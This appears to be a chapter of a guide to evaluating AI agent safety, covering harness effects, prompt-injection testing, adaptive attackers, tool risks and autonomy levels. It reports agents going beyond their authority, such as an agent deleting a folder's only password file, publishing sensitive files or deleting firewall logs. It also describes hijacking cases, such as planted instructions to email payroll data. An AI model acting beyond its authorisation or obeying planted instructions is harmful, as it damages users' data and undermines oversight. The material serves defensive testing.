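*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) found much smaller effects. Six models answered questions that test for social bias, false beliefs, flattery of the user's opinions, and the ability to refuse dangerous requests without refusing harmless ones. Each model answered directly and through three simple harnesses, giving 60,112 scored answers in total. One harness let the model reason in steps and use basic tools such as a calculator. Another had a second copy of the model criticise its draft. On average, each of these two harnesses lowered the share of safe answers by 0.8 percentage points, within the two-point margin that Gringras had preregistered for treating results as practically equivalent. The third harness, which split each question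 among several workers and combined their answers, lowered the share by 7.3 points.

Even here, some models' scores changed much more than the average did. On the flattery questions, the harness that splits up the work lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

Gringras's results are compatible with the larger gaps found elsewhere. The models answered questions, mostly multiple choice, without access to files, accounts or other people's data, so the results don't cover most of the ways a harness could make an agent more or less dangerous.

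### Why two separate scores aren't enough

A builder can't judge the safety of an agent that uses websites by combining one score for the model with another for the harness, because how safe a harness is depends on the model it runs. *Harness Matters* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows this by testing every combination of six harnesses and seven models on 505 tasks involving harmful requests, instructions hidden in web pages and deceptive page designs. The test pages recorded what each agent clicked and typed. As in *V3AST-Bench*, harmless versions of the tasks showed whether an agent was able to do the work.

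With GPT-4o, the agent avoided the harmful action 83.8% of the time in a harness called Agent-E and 42.9% of the time in another called Skyvern 2.0. With Claude Opus 4.5, it did so 75.2% of the time in Agent-E and 77.6% in Skyvern 2.0. The newer model was much safer in Skyvern 2.0 but somewhat less safe in Agent-E.

The effect of changing the harness depends on the model, which statisticians call an interaction. Wu and colleagues fitted a regression with separate terms for the harness, the model and their interaction. All three had p-values below 10⁻⁴⁵, so chance is very unlikely to explain them. The seven models they tested date from 2025 or earlier, but the newer models in the *HarnessRisk* table show the same pattern.

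### What makes the difference?

Harnesses from different companies differ in many ways at once, so comparing them doesn't show which difference caused a gap in safety. Researchers have evidence about several likely causes, but only some of it comes from experiments that change one thing at a time.

Codex's instructions to the model include "keep going until the query is completely resolved", while Mini-SWE-agent's have no such line. Feng and colleagues describe a run in which a user asked Kimi-K3, working in Codex, to make customer support files downloadable without a login. The model's reasoning identified that this would expose sensitive data and included the option of pausing, but concluded that its instructions to work autonomously ruled out asking for confirmation. It then published the change. In another run of the same task, it interpreted the same instructions differently and stopped.

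This is good evidence that such instructions can change a model's decision, but it doesn't show how much of the gap between harnesses they cause. The harness Pi also lacks them, yet GLM-5.3 caused harm on 45.5% of tasks there, 17 percentage points more than in Mini-SWE-agent. A direct test would be to delete the lines from Codex's instructions and rerun the tasks.

Bai and colleagues suggest that harnesses differ in how clearly they show the model where a message came from and what the user has authorised. In one case, GLM-5.2 gave away new login credentials in OpenClaw but refused the corresponding request in Nanobot, though they caution that comparing individual runs can't establish the cause. In OpenClaw, GLM-5.2 pointed out a specific risk in 92.2% of runs, yet the attack still succeeded in 54.7%.

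**Splitting up the task.** A harness may divide a request among several model calls, and a call that sees only a harmless-looking fragment has no reason to refuse. Gringras provides the most controlled evidence, because the same models answered the same questions with and without splitting. But the splitting step usually dropped the multiple-choice options, so the model calls were answering a different kind of question. Even without splitting, changing the question format, and with it the scoring method, moved measured safety by about 5 to 20 points on most of the benchmarks. The 7.3-point drop in measured safety with splitting is therefore partly a measurement effect, and it doesn't show how often splitting lets a harmful request through.

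**Long contexts, tools and memory.** A longer run gives the model more text to keep track of and more chances to make a mistake. Liu and colleagues found more violations in runs with more actions, but harder tasks may cause both. Lee and colleagues switched off parts of two science harnesses and repeated the adaptive attack on GPT-5.5. In STELLA, the attack's success rate went from 54% to 52% without external tools and to 56% without memory. In Biomni, it went from 56% to 60% without tools. Neither tools nor memory seems to explain most of the rise. The instructions, the repeated model calls and the order of the steps remain possible causes.

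Wu and colleagues altered individual parts of web harnesses to see which ones protect the agent. Interpreting the user's intention in more detail and having the model reason about risk helped against harmful requests. Filtering what the model sees and tying its plans to the user's goal helped against hostile web pages. Some agents did harm even when the page contained no attack. One typed card details into a credit-card field on a page for choosing courses, apparently because nothing in its harness checked whether the step was needed.

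**Settings.** One product may require the user's approval before it runs a command, while another runs it immediately. This is a plausible cause of safety differences in real use, but *HarnessSafe* and *V3AST-Bench* can't measure it because both turned off approval checks where they could. Other settings still differed in *V3AST-Bench*, where Claude Code was set to a high level of reasoning and Codex was set to a low level for GPT-5.6-Sol. When Feng and colleagues turned on reasoning for Claude Opus 4.8 in Mini-SWE-agent, the share of harmful runs fell from 27% to 23%, but the temperature setting also changed.

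### Harnesses that make little difference or help

In *V3AST-Bench*, GLM-5.3's attack success rate ranged from 28.4% to 77.0% across five harnesses, while Kimi-K3's stayed between 36.5% and 43.6% in the same five. A harness can also reduce harm. The adaptive attack succeeded on 56% of chemistry requests against GPT-5.2 alone and on 36% inside the CACTUS harness.

Those reductions came from harnesses built for other purposes. *EvoSafeHarness* (2026) describes a method for designing a protective harness for one model and one type of work. An AI designer drafts a harness from existing defences, tests it for usefulness and safety, and revises it using records of its failures. The resulting harnesses did better on both measures than CaMeL, an existing defence. On one benchmark, an adaptive attacker with 16 attempts per task succeeded less than 18% of the time. The best rules depended on the type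 of work. With the same model, a harness for handling files protected particular commands and folders, while one for finance kept track of past transactions.

### Why rates from different benchmarks don't line up

Two of these benchmarks tested GPT-5.6-Sol in nearly the same version of Codex. The attack success rate was 4.0% in *HarnessSafe* and 63.6% in *V3AST-Bench*.

Most of that difference probably comes from what each benchmark counts. In *HarnessSafe*, planted material has to survive until a later, innocent request and then cause a violation. *V3AST-Bench* has no such requirement, and in some of its tasks the user directly asks for the harmful action. *V3AST-Bench* also counts a task as compromised if any of four runs is harmful, while *HarnessSafe* runs each case once. Counting a single run would lower the compromise rate across all of Feng and colleagues' combinations modestly, from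 55% to 46%.

The benchmarks also differ in how they count tasks that an agent can't do. *V3AST-Bench* and *Harness Matters* exclude a task if the agent fails its harmless version, whereas *HarnessRisk* keeps every case and reports task completion separately. An incompetent agent therefore looks safer in *HarnessRisk*. Comparing two harnesses within one benchmark avoids most of these problems, so such comparisons deserve more weight than the absolute rates.

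Permissive settings are a problem even within one benchmark. Zhang and colleagues ran every harness in the most permissive mode that works without a person present. This allows a fair test of what the model does when nothing stops it, but it removes protections that a careful company would leave on. Excellent approval screens therefore don't improve a harness's score, and the ranking could change once they are back on. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (2026) measures how the protections built into coding agents affect attack success and ordinary work.

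### What a model developer's safety report can tell a builder

A safety report is most useful for ruling models out. In every harness tested in *V3AST-Bench*, the small model Qwen3.5-4B caused harm on 89% to 98% of its scored tasks, so changing the harness would not have made it safe. A report can also reveal weaknesses that a builder should test for, such as a tendency to follow instructions hidden in documents.

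A developer's safety report can't give the builder an attack success rate for a different agent, or reliably show which of two good models will be safer in that agent. Gringras notes that developers run the standard safety benchmarks in these reports by sending questions straight to the model, so the results cover only one part of an agent's configuration. Results from any agent tests in a report apply to the harness and settings the developer used.

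The builder has to do the remaining tests. The shop would run the same planted complaints through the old and new harnesses, keeping the model, permissions and approval rules the same. Lee and colleagues recommend also testing the bare model on the same requests, to show whether a weakness was already in the model or appeared with the harness. If the shop wants to change the model as well, it should test all four combinations of old and new model and harness, because two changes that are each safe alone may not be safe together.

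Harnesses also change between releases. Zhang and colleagues tested version 2.1.133 of Claude Code, and Feng and colleagues tested version 2.1.220 later the same year. The shop should therefore pin the harness version as well as the model.

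## How do you test an agent that is given new tools or data?

A courier offers the online shop access to its parcel-tracking service, so the refund agent can check whether a lamp reached the customer before issuing a refund. The tool takes a parcel number and returns a delivery record, and a few dozen test parcels would show whether it works.

It is harder to test whether the agent is still safe, because the connection adds more than a function. The agent can now query another company's system. The model now reads the tool's description and every delivery record, including notes that drivers and recipients typed. The agent needs a credential, usually a secret key, to log in to the courier's service. The shop also has a new supplier, which can change the service later without asking. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies note that an agent's collection of keys, prompts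 and company data makes it an attractive target.

New data needs the same care, even if the agent can only read it. Testers should find out who can write to the source and what harm a leak would do. Any customer can post a product review, so giving the agent a database of reviews lets any customer put text in front of the model. Outsiders can't write to a payroll file, but some would like to read it, so the danger there is a leak.

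### Two harmless tools can be dangerous together

Say the shop also has an office assistant, an agent that summarises suppliers' documents and can read the company's private files. Testers hide an instruction in a supplier's document, telling the agent to send the payroll file to an outside address. The agent has no way to send anything, so the attack success rate is 0%. A month later the shop adds an email tool. Testers check that it sends the right message to the right person, and it does.

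The agent passed a separate test for each ability, but with both it could email the payroll file to whoever wrote the hidden instruction. The earlier 0% doesn't rule this out, because the model may have tended to follow hidden instructions all along, and the test couldn't show it while the agent lacked the means to carry them out. The shop therefore has to repeat the old test with the new email tool connected.

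Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the safety report that came with the model, describes a similar attack on an agent that summarises an inbox. The attacker's email contains a hidden instruction to forward a month of internal messages. The attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes, so they don't have to pick a victim.

Longer chains of routine actions can also be harmful. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) repeats an example from earlier research. Listing the files in a folder, encrypting them and deleting the originals are all routine administrative jobs, but in that order they amount to a ransomware attack.

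Five tools make ten pairs, and a sixth adds five more, so testers need a way to choose which pairs to test. They could record whether each tool reads private data, brings in text that outsiders can write, or can send or change something. If a new tool gives the agent the only one of these three abilities it lacked, testers need to run hijacking tests on the whole agent.

### A hijacking test, step by step

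In a hijacking test, the agent does a legitimate job and comes across a planted instruction along the way. The best-known set of such tests is AgentDojo, which Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *AgentDojo*. It began with 97 realistic tasks and 629 security test cases, in simulated versions of an office, a bank, a travel agency and a Slack workspace. A test of the shop's office assistant in the same style would go like this:

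1. An employee asks the agent to summarise the new supplier documents and email the summary to a manager.
2. The tester plants an instruction in one of the documents, in a place where a real outsider could have written it.
3. Before the run, the tester defines the harmful outcome so that a program can check for it: the simulated mail server has sent payroll data to an outside address.
4. The agent does its work in the sandbox.
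5. The program inspects the mail server and records separately whether the manager received a correct summary and whether payroll data left the company.

Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) explain in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* that AgentDojo checks outcomes this way to avoid relying on a language model as the judge. AgentDojo also gives the agent the attacker's task as an ordinary user request, to check that the agent can do it.

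The results of 100 runs might look like this:

| | Payroll data stayed private | Payroll data leaked |
|---|---|---|
| Summary correct | 85 | 4 |
| Summary wrong or missing | 9 | 2 |

Here the usefulness score is 89% and the attack success rate is 6%. In four runs, the manager got a good summary but the agent also leaked the file, so a test of the summary alone would have passed those runs. The usefulness score also reveals when an agent is safe only because it refuses to open supplier documents.

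### Attackers who adapt

AgentDojo's first attacks were fairly simple, as Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledged. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), shows how much the choice of attack matters. It describes tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models that best resisted AgentDojo's attacks. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then used some of the office tasks to write new attacks for this model. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time on office tasks they had held back.

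The agent was the same in both tests. The new attacks also worked in the bank, travel and Slack environments, which suggests that an attacker doesn't need to know much about the system. CAISI also added more serious harms to the test set and often got the agent to carry them out. These included running a program from an untrusted address and sending personalised phishing emails to everyone the user was due to meet.

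Tests that use a fixed set of attacks overstate safety because developers can train a model, or build a filter, to stop the attacks they already know. A real attacker can study the defence and write a new attack. An adaptive test imitates this by proposing an attack, running it against the defended agent, scoring how close it came to succeeding, then revising it and trying again.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) used adaptive attacks to test 12 published defences against prompt injections and jailbreaks (requests worded to get round a model's safety rules). Most of the defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks beat most of them more than 90% of the time. Two of the defences made simple changes to the text the model receives. One marked the trusted parts, and the other repeated the user's request after the untrusted material.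 Attack success rates against these two were as low as 1% with AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but above 95% for both with adaptive attacks.

People are also good at hijacking agents. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, analysed a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. In most scenarios, the attacker had to cause the harm and also keep any sign of it out of the agent's final reply. The attempts succeeded 8,648 times, including at least once against every model. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attackers still broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios.

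Dziemian and colleagues then took attacks that had succeeded against one model and tried them on others. The 44 that had worked against Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had worked against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. A team that tests a strong model with attacks collected from weak ones will therefore get a good score almost regardless of how safe the model is. The team also can't assume that a more capable model is harder to hijack. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that the number of successful attacks was not consistently related to capability.

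### Stronger attackers in 2026

That competition tested models from 2025, and the best models have since become much harder to hijack with known attacks. According to Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, attacks from the competition succeed less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models.

They then built a stronger attacker from 16 AI agents in eight teams that shared notes and could see one another's best attempts. In each of 100 scenarios, the attacker tried to make the model carry out a harmless tool call unrelated to the user's request, such as logging a blood pressure reading while booking a tutor. A harmless goal tests whether a model obeys planted instructions at all, because a model might refuse a plainly malicious one only because it recognised the harm.

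Weaker Gemini models hijacked Gemini 4 Argon in at most 1% of scenarios within 150 tries each. When Argon was the attacker, it succeeded in 13% of scenarios within 150 tries and in 34% within the full 320. Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash were each hijacked in 99% of scenarios. Kurakin and colleagues switched off the defences that Google places around its models, so the Gemini figures don't measure the security of Google's products.

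Anthropic's results for Fable 5.1, published in September 2026, also depend heavily on the attacker. On 1,804 stored attacks from the competitions, the success rate was 0.1% for one attempt and 1.0% for 15. Anthropic also tested coding agents with Shade, an automated attacker made by Gray Swan, which runs the competitions. Gray Swan trained Shade on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it against newer models on the same scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. It later trained a stronger version for longer. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded. "Probes" are detectors that inspect a tool's output before the model acts on it.

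| Model, with reasoning on | Earlier Shade | Stronger Shade | Stronger Shade, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 56.9% | 12.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.7% | 86.9% | 34.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 90.9% | 18.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.5% | 15.8% |

Opus 5 looked safer than both Fable models against the earlier attacker, but it did worst of all against the stronger one. A weak attack can therefore mislead a team about both how safe a model is and which model to choose.

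These tests are deliberately harsh. A real attacker could rarely practise on the exact scenario or make 200 attempts unnoticed. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2, so the figures describe the previous version.

A team that records its agent's model simply as "Fable 5.1" would miss that two models are involved, because one of Anthropic's safety filters sends requests that look like hacking to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the stronger Shade test, the filter sent about 64% of requests to Opus 4.8, and every successful attack came through that model. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. That is encouraging, but the filter had already removed the most suspicious requests, so nobody knows how Fable 5.1 would have handled them.

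Scores on stored attacks also change when the set of attacks changes. When Opus 5 came out, The Decoder reported an attack success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts. Anthropic's September figure for the same model was 4.8%, but by then Anthropic was reporting on nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, so the higher figure doesn't mean that Opus 5 had got worse.

### Why repeated attempts matter

If each attempt independently has the same probability p of working, an attacker who makes k attempts succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With a 1% chance per attempt, the attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts.

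Measured success rates usually climb more slowly than the formula predicts. CAISI tried five harmful tasks 25 times each, and the average success rate rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25. The formula would predict almost 100%. It overestimates because the chance of success differs between tasks. Some attacks work nearly every time, while others keep failing however often the attacker tries. Testers therefore have to measure repeated attempts directly.

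The type of tool also matters. VentureBeat reported figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attack attempts failed. When the agent worked through a graphical screen without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, the rate at that point was 57.1%. A team that gives a coding agent control of a screen can't rely on its earlier test results from coding alone.

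The number of attempts to test depends on how the attacker gets in. An attacker who must pose as a supplier may get only a few tries, but the shop's complaint form might accept thousands of messages. Limiting how many complaints one person can send would be a security measure, and the test should use the same limit. Each stored attack also needs several runs, because Dziemian and colleagues found that many successful attacks failed when repeated on the same model.

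### Tools that change after approval

A tool can pass every test and then change without any action by the shop. The simplest change is a new description. If the harness fetches descriptions from the supplier, one added sentence can steer the model just as a planted document can. The agencies recommend a standard format for descriptions that avoids persuasive language. The shop could also keep a copy of each approved description, compare it with the current one at the start of every session and refuse to load the tool if they differ. It could use *AgentAssay*'s mutations, which include misleading tool descriptions, to check whether its tests would detect such a change.

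Comparing descriptions doesn't help when a connector's behavior changes but its name and description don't. The agencies warn that some tools load new software packages while they run. If the shop runs the connector on its own computers, it can stay on one version and check the file's hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents that changes if they do. A service on the supplier's computers is harder to check because the shop can't see the code. The shop can send it the same requests every day, look for unexpected replies, and limit what the agent's key allows.

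A third problem is that attackers publish malicious tools under names that match or resemble trusted ones, which the agencies call squatting. To test for this, the shop could put a harmless decoy with a similar name in the sandbox, ask the agent to install the real package and see which one it installs.

The agencies describe these dangers but don't say how often they occur, and benchmarks such as *HarnessSafe* can't measure how often suppliers' tools turn malicious in practice.

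### Testing the defences

The agencies advise organisations to allow only approved tools in approved versions, and to keep checking that those are secure. The shop tests its list of approved tools by trying to load an unlisted tool, an unapproved version of a listed tool and an altered copy of one, all of which should fail. Ordinary software enforces the list, so the result doesn't depend on what the model decides. But the list can't stop an attack that arrives through an approved tool, as in the payroll example, where the shop had approved both the file reader and the email tool.

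The agencies also recommend checking authorisation at every request. Testers can withdraw a permission mid-session and confirm that the next call that needs it fails. They can also bypass the model and use the agent's credentials to send forbidden requests directly to the order database, such as a request for another customer's order. This covers the worst case, in which an attacker fully controls what the model writes. It doesn't catch requests that are within the rules but wrong, such as a $90 refund to an impostor.

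A more ambitious defence keeps untrusted text away from the part of the agent that can act. The agencies suggest separate roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator". In the shop, the reader would be a model with no tools that turns a complaint into an order number, a fault chosen from a fixed list and an amount. The actuator would receive only those three items and decide on the refund. None of them could carry an instruction hidden in the complaint, although a customer could still lie about the amount. Testers should look hardest at any field that allows free text, because it could let an instruction through. Kurakin and colleagues name CaMeL and FIDES as designs that apply this kind of security engineering to agents.

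Developers can also train the model itself to resist attacks. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI trained an automated attacker at large scale and used it to harden GPT-5.6. The attacker was trained less on images and on attacks spread over several turns, so developers whose agents read screenshots or hold long conversations should test those cases separately.

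Detectors are less certain than fixed rules because an attacker can word an instruction to get past them. In the Shade results, the probes cut the attack success rate by about 80% for Opus 5 but only by about 19% for Sonnet 5. Even with the probes on, the stronger Shade still succeeded against Fable 5.1 at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios. In Anthropic's browser tests, combining probes with a second filter that blocks dangerous tool calls lowered the attack success rate against Fable 5.1 from 2.6% to zero across 110 scenarios. Those attacks came from tests on an older model, so they were not tailored to the combined defence.

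A fair test of a detector includes attacks designed to beat it. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) compares attackers who don't adapt, attackers who reuse pages made for another agent, and attackers who refine their pages against the defence being tested. The last group gets up to ten rounds of feedback, which can include the defence's explanation of its decision.

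### What the defences cost

A defence can also block legitimate work. If a guard wrongly blocks 2% of harmless tool calls and a refund takes four calls, about 8% of legitimate refunds would run into a block. *StepGuard* (2026), which places a guard model in front of each tool call, therefore measures completed tasks as well as attack success. One of its test sets, AgentDyn, includes helpful instructions from third parties. For example, when an agent tries to find a parcel, the courier's service might reply that the agent must repeat its request with a postcode. A defence that ignores every instruction in a tool's reply would prevent hijacking, but it would also stop the agent from finding the parcel.

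Anthropic's tables show how far the probes reduce attacks, but not how often they interrupt harmless work. The tables also show that, on the stored attacks, the separate filters passed the job to an older model in 23% of Fable 5.1's runs overall and in about half of its coding runs. All of those runs contained an attack, so the share in ordinary work could be much lower.

Separating the part of the agent that reads from the part that acts has a different drawback: the agent loses any information that the fixed fields leave out. If a customer explains that the lamp was a gift and asks for a replacement at another address, the request doesn't fit the shop's three fields, and an employee would have to take over. The shop can measure this loss by running ordinary requests that contain no planted attack, with the defence on and off, and comparing the results task by task.

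## How do you test the effect of more autonomy and wider permissions?

Every refund has needed an employee's approval since the shop's agent went live, and nearly all of the agent's requests have been correct. The owner now wants to let refunds under $50 go through without approval and raise the agent's limit from $100 to $500. The model, harness and tools stay the same, so the shop's existing test scores may not change.

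Capability, permission and supervision are different things, though people often confuse them. The owner's first change loosens supervision, which is how closely people watch the agent and how often they must approve its actions. The second widens the agent's permissions. Neither improves its capability, such as its skill at working out the right refund from an order record.

An agent's permissions can also differ from its delegated scope, the term *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) uses for what somebody asked the agent to do. If an agent is handling a customer's complaint about a lamp, the payment service would also accept a refund for a chair the customer bought in March. Nobody asked for that refund, but the access settings allow it, so testers have to watch what the agent does.

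### Two scales of autonomy

Engineers have graded automation by level for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for remotely operated undersea equipment. ARC takes its own scale for AI agents from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which defines each level by the user's role.

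*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, July 2026) proposes rating each agent's capability from C1 to C5 and, separately, the autonomy that the organisation allows it from A1 to A5.

| Level | User's role (Feng and colleagues) | Allowed autonomy (Zheng and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator: directs the work and calls on the agent for help | A1: the agent does one small task when a person calls it |
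| 2 | Collaborator: shares the planning and the work, and can take over | A2: the agent advises and people carry out every action |
| 3 | Consultant: gives advice and preferences while the agent leads | A3: the agent acts, and people approve its actions or can limit or reverse them |
| 4 | Approver: steps in when the agent is stuck or an action is consequential | A4: people set goals and limits but don't approve individual actions |
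| 5 | Observer: can watch the agent or switch it off | A5: people set policy and the agent makes the decisions |

The two scales use the same numbers for different things. If employees approve only the larger refunds, the shop's agent is at level 4 on Feng and colleagues' scale. On Zheng and colleagues' scale it is at most A3, because people still approve individual actions. "Level 4" is therefore ambiguous in a test record, so the shop should write down the actual approval rule.

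They also disagree about whether capability should limit autonomy. Zheng and colleagues say it should, so an agent rated C2, which can reason but hardly plan or act, may go no higher than A2. Feng and colleagues set no such limit. They argue that a fairly weak agent can run unattended if its task is simple and well defined, such as an agent that can only use a calculator. Zheng and colleagues concede that a less capable system might get more freedom within a tight scope, which is hard to reconcile with their own limits. Those limits make more sense for open-ended work, where nobody can list in advance what the agent will have to handle.

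Zheng and colleagues say the earlier scale doesn't help decide which level an agent should have. Their procedure starts at the ceiling and lowers the level until the organisation accepts the risk, which depends on how much harm an action could do, whether anyone could undo it and who would be accountable. They work at ExxonMobil and describe two of its systems. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It is rated C4 but runs at A3, because an unsupervised repair could corrupt other data. The other advises engineers on oil wells. It is rated C3 but runs at A2, because nobody can undo a sizing mistake once the equipment is down the well. Zheng and colleagues have not yet evaluated how well the framework works across the company's projects.

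Feng and colleagues propose a test called assisted evaluation. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it misses the required pass rate, it tries again with a person who can approve or reject its actions, then with one who also gives advice, and so on. The first round that reaches the pass rate shows the least help the agent needs. The test measures only success, so it could miss an agent that completes every refund alone but reads other customers' orders along the way.

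### Varying one thing at a time

A fuller experiment tests the same agent on the same tasks under all nine combinations of three approval rules and three levels of access. The agent needs approval for every action, for risky actions only, or for none. With read-only access, the refund agent can look up orders and draft replies. With limited write access, it can refund the current customer up to $100. With broad access, it can refund any order up to $5,000. The shop should decide beforehand which results would justify a change.

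The shop needs to measure four things for each combination. The first is task success. The second is how often the agent does something outside its task, with attempts counted separately from actions that take effect. The third is the most harm the agent could do, which an engineer works out from the settings. With a limit of $500 per refund, ten refunds an hour, no approvals and one check a day, the agent could pay out $120,000 before anyone noticed. The fourth is how many of the agent's mistakes the reviewers catch, which testers can measure by planting mistakes for them to find.

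The value of an approval rule depends largely on what share of wrong requests reviewers catch. Suppose the agent makes five wrong refund requests in every 1,000. Without approvals, the shop pays all five. If reviewers catch 60% of them, it pays two. If reviewers catch only 14%, it pays about four, so approvals use a lot of staff time to stop roughly one mistake.

The effect of permissions is hard to isolate because an agent may request something different on each run. Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, solved this by recording one request from the model and replaying it unchanged under different credentials. The 128 scenarios involved files, calendars, email and payments, and each contained a planted instruction. Five small models carried out harmful actions in 8.9% to 37.8% of their valid decisions with broad credentials, and in none with credentials limited to the task.

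The models requested the same number of forbidden actions in both cases, 2,054 in total, so the narrower credentials contained the damage without making the models safer. Hagverdiyev wrote the limits by hand and defined harm as a successful request outside them, so any system that enforced the limits correctly would also score zero. A company has to work out the right limits itself, and may get them wrong. The experiment also didn't check whether the agents finished their tasks correctly. After a refusal, the share of models' next steps that were safe ranged from 54% to 100%. Replay can't predict what a model will do after a refusal, so the shop also needs complete runs under each setting.

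Narrow permissions can't stop an agent from doing harm with the actions they allow. *Permitted but Unauthorized* tested competing agents and found that blocking out-of-scope actions prevented most of the harm to rivals when an agent could win its task legitimately. An agent could still disadvantage a rival by misreporting the state of its own task.

### What a written limit does

Instructions also change how far an agent goes beyond its task. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on harmless requests such as tidying a folder. One folder contained some junk files and an old-looking file that held the only copy of a company's passwords. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, deleted everything in the folder, including the password file.

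Each of the 500 scenarios came in two versions, identical except that one stated what the user had authorised. In a paired comparison, Claude Code took an out-of-scope action in 0.0% of runs with the statement and 17.1% without it. Omitting the statement raised the rate by 12 to 17 percentage points for every model that Qu and colleagues compared across harnesses. Writing down the limits is therefore useful, and it takes little effort. But a test whose prompts state the limits will make an agent look safer than it is with users who don't state them, so testers should run both versions.

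Qu and colleagues also found out-of-scope rates of 0.2% to 4.5% in OpenHands, a harness that asks before continuing, and 5.4% to 27.7% in three harnesses that were more permissive. The difference fits the idea that asking helps, but a cleaner test would turn asking on and off within one harness.

Agents go beyond what the user authorised often enough that it is worth measuring. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) reports that they did so in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. In one run, Gemini 3.8 Flash searched outside its workspace and read a private finance file. Having the models reason for longer made no significant difference overall.

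### The patching agent and the firewall logs

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies use an invented example to show how these controls differ. A company lets its patch-installing agent write almost anywhere on the company's computers. A malicious insider outside the privileged IT group asks the agent to apply a security patch and adds, "while you are at it, please clean up the firewall logs". Those logs record network traffic and could reveal an intrusion. The agent installs the patch and deletes the logs because its permissions allow both.

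The agencies recommend several controls that would change the outcome. The table takes them one at a time.

| What the company changes | What happens to the logs | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Permission: the agent can't write to the logs | The deletion fails, whatever the model requests | A patch that runs with wider rights might still reach them |
| Approval rule: a person must approve any log deletion | They stay until somebody approves | The reviewer may approve out of habit |
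| Instruction: the agent must never delete logs | The model probably leaves them alone | A request to "free up disk space" might get round the rule |
| Identity check: only the IT group can use the agent | The system rejects the whole request | An insider in the IT group can still ask |

Each control needs a different test. Testers check the permission by trying to delete a log directly with the agent's own credentials. One attempt by each route is nearly enough, because the model is not involved. Testing the instruction requires many runs with different wordings, because it only affects what the model tends to do. Testing the approval rule requires real reviewers, and testing the identity check requires requests from both kinds of employee. After each change, testers also send an ordinary patching request to confirm that the agent can still do its job.

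The permission is the most reliable of the four but the least flexible. An IT employee may have a good reason to remove old logs, and a reviewer can distinguish that request from the insider's. The agencies add that designers or operators should decide which actions need approval, because an agent that makes this decision could skip approval when it matters.

### Do reviewers notice mistakes?

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment close to the basic one. 113 people who don't work in software supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those seven. In a second group, a model approved the routine actions and passed ten to the person, including all seven bad ones. That group blocked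 53.9% of the bad actions. With about 40 people in each group, the difference is too small to mean much.

A third group wrote standing rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They blocked only about 40% of the assistant's mistakes. Most of their rules told the assistant to ask first, and they usually agreed when it did. People who had to approve every action also caught some mistakes far more often than others. Only 21% let the assistant announce publicly that the user was travelling, but 88% let it phone the airport, which nobody had requested but sounds helpful.

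Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 professionals, paid as testers, each met one plainly dangerous command among ordinary permission requests in Claude Code. They stopped 13.6% of these commands, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

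The difference from Yan's 60% probably has several causes. More than a third of the actions in Yan's simulation were out of scope, so people had reason to stay alert, and they read plain descriptions instead of computer commands. A shop that measures its own reviewers should therefore plant mistakes during a normal shift, about as rarely as real ones occur. If half the test requests are fraudulent, the test will greatly overstate the catch rate.

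Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers may have cared less than usual because the code wasn't theirs. Among the real sessions that its safety systems flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose their own settings, which could explain part of the gap. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

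Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are harmless, so that figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests that they pay attention when a decision seems worth it.

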